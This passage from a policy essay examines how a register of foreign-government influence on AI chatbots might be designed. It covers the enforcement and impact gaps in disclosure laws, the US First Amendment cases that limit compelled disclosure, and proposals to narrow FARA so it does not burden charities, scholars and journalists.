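The disclosure laws that Shen and colleagues studied often fail in three ways. Governments ask for information that doesn't serve the law's stated purpose, don't enforce the requirement, or publish facts that don't change what anyone does. The researchers call these the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. Their subject is data about AI training, but an influence register could fail in the same ways.

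A report that a developer accepted a ministry's archive doesn't show whether the archive ended up in a particular model, since the developer may have filtered it out. To find out, a researcher would need to submit a document from the archive and learn whether the training data contained it. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires developers to allow such checks.

Congress would therefore have to choose what the register is for. To show users who paid for a page that a chatbot cites, the register would need web addresses that software can read. To show the public which governments pressured developers, the register would need the wording of requests and the companies' responses. A long description of everything a developer does would serve neither purpose well.

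Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped using random sampling to check labels. From 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Vitamin content can at least be measured in a laboratory, whereas testing a model cannot confirm a developer's claim that it received no letter from an embassy.

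The researchers recommend giving one agency the main responsibility and enough staff, and setting penalties that match the scale of the violation. California's training-data law, AB 2013, doesn't name an enforcement agency or set a standard format. Violations would probably fall under a state law with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for some violations. For a developer with billions in revenue, paying California's penalty could cost less than admitting something that invites a lawsuit.

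An influence register has an advantage because two parties know about most contacts with developers. If both the hired agent and the company must report, either could expose the other's failure to do so. Requests from embassies lack that check, so protecting employees who reveal missing reports would matter more. The America First Policy Institute recommends such protection for AI workers who report violations of transparency commitments, and possibly rewarding them from any resulting penalties.

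The impact gap may be the hardest to close. American home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms, which Shen and colleagues cite as an example of information that overwhelms the people it should help. Disclosure rules can also encourage overreporting. After a US law required food labels to list sesame, companies listed it as an ingredient on more products because overreporting was less risky than leaving it out. Developers who feared a fine for one missing request might similarly overwhelm the regulator with routine emails.

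Few people will consult a register before asking a chatbot about a war. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can explain technical records to the public. ChatGPT's warning about the Hanover Institute reached users in roughly this way, through news stories based on FARA filings.

Developers can also use the information directly, even if nobody reads it. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a developer that, before training, removed domains listed on public and custom blacklists of disinformation sources. This shows that a public list can change what goes into a model, but it doesn't show that the filtering improved the model's answers. It is also only one example, from a developer unusually concerned about Russian propaganda.

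## How far governments may compel these disclosures

A register requires people to disclose information they might prefer to keep private, and in the United States the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Courts treat a law that forces someone to speak much like one that silences them. How closely a judge examines such a law depends on who has to speak and about what.

Under "strict scrutiny", the government must have a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim, and the government nearly always loses. Courts review many disclosure laws under "exacting scrutiny", which requires an important reason and a close fit between that reason and the information demanded. The government faces a much easier test when it requires a company to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about something the company sells. The cases closest to an influence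 register concern mail, films, charities, newspapers and social media.

### Foreign mail and Canadian films

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from certain countries if officials judged it "communist political propaganda", a category based on FARA's definition of propaganda. The addressee received a card and had 20 days to ask for the item before the Post Office destroyed it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*.

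In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it made people ask the government in writing for their own mail. A schoolteacher without tenure, for example, might be afraid to ask. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners’ Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to hold definitively that listeners have First Amendment rights independent of the speaker's.

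Listeners' rights matter here because a foreign speaker may have no First Amendment rights. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad can't claim them. But American listeners can, so a law that cut them off from a foreign ministry's web pages would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

The main Supreme Court case on FARA and free speech began when Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Justice Department had classified all three as "political propaganda", the term FARA used until 1995. Keene submitted a Gallup poll in which 49% of people said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown such films.

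In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), five Supreme Court justices upheld FARA's use of the term "political propaganda" because the law defined it neutrally and didn't stop anyone from showing the films it applied to. The three dissenters thought the term would "taint the message" in practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas*.

The case supports FARA less than it may seem to, because Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the registration, filing and disclosure duties were "not at issue". His reasoning still favors those duties. He wrote that Congress had only required distributors to add information that would help the public judge the material, and that FARA, unlike the postal law, did not withhold any material. He also noted that Keene could remove the labels before showing the films, since only the registered agent had to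 attach them.

### Donor lists

California required charities that operated or raised money there to disclose their largest donors to the state attorney general. The threshold was $5,000 or 2% of the charity's budget (Gibson Dunn, 2021). The state was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it had mistakenly put thousands of charities' donor lists online, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

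In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's donor-disclosure rule for charities by six votes to three. California wanted the donor lists to help it catch fraud, but it collected them from about 60,000 charities a year and rarely used them. Howe (2021), in *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules*, reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in dissent that the ruling could affect other disclosure laws, including those on campaign contributions.

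The Court strengthened donors' protection on April 29, 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a nonprofit, First Choice Women's Resource Centers, for information about its donors. The justices unanimously held that the subpoena injured the group even before any court enforced it, because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). The group could therefore go straight to federal court. The justices didn't decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

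That ruling could affect proposals to let the Justice Department demand documents in civil FARA investigations. If the department demanded the names of an anonymous website's funders, the site's owner could argue that the demand had already done harm.

### Newspapers and social media

After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland passed a law covering websites that sold political ads and had at least 100,000 visitors a month. Within 48 hours of a sale, a site had to post the buyer's name, who controlled the buyer and the price. It also had to keep records for state inspectors. The Washington Post and other news publishers sued, and in *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked the law as it applied to them.

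The court's main concern was that Maryland's law burdened websites instead of political speakers. A candidate will put up with paperwork to win votes, but a website can refuse political ads and sell the space to somebody else. Google had already stopped taking such ads in Maryland. The law also did little about foreign interference, because Russian operatives had mostly used unpaid posts. Maryland couldn't identify any foreign-sourced political ads on news sites. The judges suggested that the state put the same duties on ad buyers. The Brennan Center, a legal research group that supported Maryland, had argued that rules for ad sellers deserved no stricter review than other campaign disclosure rules.

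A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and "foreign political interference". In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

The judges reasoned that such a report reveals a company's opinions on disputed political questions, such as whether stories about a seized laptop count as foreign interference. They applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that its law could survive it. The judges suggested that the state could instead ask whether a company moderates a certain kind of content, or request a sample of removed posts, but they didn't promise that either would be constitutional. California settled the case in February 2025 and gave up the disputed requirements.

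### Questions for paid agents

Adding questions about chatbots to FARA's forms would have the best chance in court. An agent that has agreed to spread a foreign government's message wants people to see it, so a few more questions are unlikely to keep the agent quiet. The Fourth Circuit reasoned the same way about candidates. The answers are also facts the agent already knows, such as which pages it published, for whom and at what cost. FARA has about 550 registrants, far fewer than the 60,000 charities in California, and the public can use the filings for the purpose Stevens described.

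Agents could still challenge the questions. Many of FARA's duties depend on whether speech is political, which often leads courts to apply strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has never decided whether compulsory registration is constitutional. A question about every page a chatbot might read would be hard to defend because chatbots can read most of the web, so one limited to pages meant for AI systems would be easier to defend.

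### Reports from AI developers

An AI developer would have a stronger objection to reporting its contacts with foreign governments, because it hasn't agreed to speak for any of them and a report could expose its own editorial decisions. To avoid conflict with *X Corp.*, a law should require only facts, such as "An embassy asked us on March 3 to rename a territory." A developer would be giving an opinion if it had to list all the "propaganda" it received or explain why its model still uses the word "occupied".

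It is harder to say whether a government may make a developer disclose whether it agreed to the request. The answer is a fact, but it reveals a choice about the model's output, and courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's output is its developer's speech. That answer is also one of the most useful facts a register could include for the public. Congress could put this requirement in a separate clause, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest in force.

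A developer might also do what Google did in Maryland and avoid the duty by refusing to deal with foreign officials. That would prevent some pressure, but it would also end useful contacts, such as a ministry's offer of text in a language with little training data. A short disclosure form would make refusal less attractive. Limiting the duty to the largest developers would also help, since the Fourth Circuit objected that Maryland treated small local papers the same as Facebook.

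Lack of evidence could be the biggest obstacle to a disclosure law. Maryland lost partly because it had no example of the ads it was worried about, and there is little evidence of private requests to AI developers. India complained about Gemini in public, and the UAE's version of ChatGPT was for its own government. Before passing a law, Congress would need better evidence that foreign governments privately seek changes to what Americans read. Hearings or voluntary reports from developers might provide it.

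Supporters could point to the rules that require exporters to report requests to join foreign boycotts. A federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the boycott regulations in 1984, but that challenge was mainly to a ban on answering boycott questionnaires. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the government can require reports from a company whose product is text.

### Labels in chatbot answers

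Requiring chatbots to name a page's sponsor in their answers would help users most, but it would be the hardest of the three requirements to defend. The government would be dictating part of the answer, and developers would compare themselves to the newspapers in Maryland. *Keene* wouldn't help the government much, because a developer whose chatbot quotes a labeled page is in the senator's position rather than the agent's.

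Since companies sell access to chatbots, the government could ask courts to apply the easier test for required disclosures of facts about products. It would have a fair argument if the chatbot only had to repeat the publisher's own label, for example that Clock Tower X distributes a page for the State of Israel. A phrase such as "state-linked source" is more open to dispute because someone has to decide which sources it covers. Broadcasters must disclose when a foreign government pays for a program, but the Fourth Circuit refused to treat broadcasting rules, which depend on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, as a model for the internet.

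A label doesn't keep anything from readers, so it avoids the problem in *Lamont*. However, developers who found labeling a nuisance might drop every labeled page, and users would lose lawful foreign material that no official had banned. A government order to exclude those pages would be much harder to defend.

The safest option is a public list of registrants' web addresses, because developers could decide for themselves how to use it. If a company promised its users sponsor labels and then left them out, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception.

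### Charities, scholars and journalists

A law can survive in court and still frighten people who have done nothing wrong. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on laws affecting charities, considers FARA too broad and vague. ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* says that the law has been repeatedly "weaponized" against nonprofits and activists. Its summaries of Justice Department advisory opinions show how ordinary the work can be:

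- In June 2023, the department told a nonprofit that teaches a foreign language to register for a project with an association that a foreign government funded. The contract required the nonprofit to link historical topics to current issues.
- In February 2024, it told a media consultant to register for promoting the head of a foreign religious organization as a champion of interfaith cooperation.
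- In March 2024, it told an American group to register because of its "coordination" with a foreign party and government office, although the group denied acting at their request or under their direction.

Other opinions were more lenient. In August 2024 the department decided that a journalist could attend a conference at a foreign government's expense without registering, if the journalist had no obligation to the government afterwards. In May 2023 it decided that a nonprofit could lobby Congress for more support for another country's security without registering, because the nonprofit was acting on its own initiative. The risk is greatest for people who share a foreign government's view and have some contact with it, as many scholars, aid workers and reporters do.

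Registration can also bring disadvantages beyond paperwork. During the pandemic, for example, Congress barred registered foreign agents from receiving forgivable loans. Broad official language, such as the Justice Department's September 2026 warning, may also deter people who never have to register.

Governments can use such laws to weaken their critics, as Georgia and Hungary have done. In 2024 Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, passed a law requiring nonprofits and media outlets that got more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Election monitors and anti-corruption groups were especially exposed because they relied on Western grants. Many refused to register. In 2025 the party added a second law, with prison sentences of up to five years, and presented it as a copy of FARA.

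Hungary's 2017 law required organizations that received more than 7.2 million forints a year from abroad, about €23,000 at the time, to register and to state on their websites and publications that they had foreign support. The European Union's highest court ruled against the law in 2020, partly because it violated the rights to privacy and freedom of association. Hungary repealed the law the next year, but in 2023 it created a Sovereignty Protection Office, which soon began investigating the local branch of Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó.

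Hungary's 2017 law and Georgia's 2024 law both relied on foreign funding alone, whereas FARA requires a person to act for a foreign principal. These laws are therefore better evidence against funding tests, such as the one in the FRONT Act, than against FARA. Georgia's 2025 law is more troubling for FARA's defenders because Georgian Dream could borrow the American wording for much the same purpose.

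### Narrowing FARA

In 2021 a task force of lawyers, academics and former Justice Department officials proposed a narrower FARA. The American Bar Association's *FARA* (2021) contains its report, which speaks for the association's International Law Section and not for the whole association. Its main proposals to Congress were to:

- limit foreign principals to governments, political parties and those acting on their behalf
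- remove the word "request" from the definition of an agent
- cover media organizations only if a foreign principal directs and controls what they distribute in the United States
- replace "agent" with a less stigmatizing word, such as "representative"
- let the Justice Department demand documents and impose fines in civil cases

Case A would still require registration under these rules. In case D, the American firm would no longer need an exemption, because the carmaker is a private company. A blogger who wrote ten pages as an unpaid favor to an embassy would probably no longer have to register, and neither would an engineer who adjusted a model's answers as a favor. Losing the engineer's disclosure matters because such favors are hard to discover in other ways.

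The task force also wanted foreign principals to certify under penalty of perjury that their agents' exhibits are correct. Havas would then have had to certify Clock Tower X's phrase "Activities consistent with the registration". The proposed investigative powers make more sense alongside the narrower definitions, because a power to demand documents is less threatening when the law covers fewer people.

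Barry would also narrow "political activities" and wants a separate statute for foreign digital misinformation. That statute could be harder to defend than FARA because, if it applied only to misinformation, officials would have to decide what was false, which disclosure laws since 1938 have not required them to do.

### Testing a narrower trigger

A rule written for AI could cover fewer people than even the task force's version of FARA by applying only when a foreign state pays or directs someone who intends to change AI models' outputs. Supporters can reply to ICNL that the rule would not apply to most charities, scholars and journalists.

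A historian who agrees with China about Taiwan and complains to OpenAI about ChatGPT's answers wouldn't have to register, because no state is paying or directing her. Neither would a journalist at a conference who isn't trying to change a model, or a religious leader's consultant who doesn't work for a state.

But the rule would still cover a university that used a grant from Kazakhstan to compile Kazakh texts for AI developers, because the university wants models to answer better in Kazakh. The rule could also cover a refugee charity that gets aid money from Sweden and formats its web pages so that chatbots will cite them. As more organizations routinely format their pages this way, requiring an intent to influence chatbots will exclude fewer of them.

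Two changes would fix most of these problems. The law could require disclosure only when a foreign state paid for or directed the particular work, so Swedish money for shelters wouldn't count. The work would also have to promote the state's political interests, which would normally exclude the Kazakh collection. These limits would make evasion easier, because a government could give a friendly institute a general grant and trust it to know what to write. Congress could cover general grants if other evidence showed that the government expected the work in return, but investigators would often struggle to find that evidence.

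Careful wording offers much less protection against a government that acts in bad faith. Officials could claim that a Western embassy had directed an election monitor's work and open an investigation, which might scare off donors and staff even if the case later failed. In the United States, *First Choice* lets nonprofits bring early challenges to some demands for donors' names in front of an independent judge, but critics of a government that controls the courts can't count on having an independent judge.
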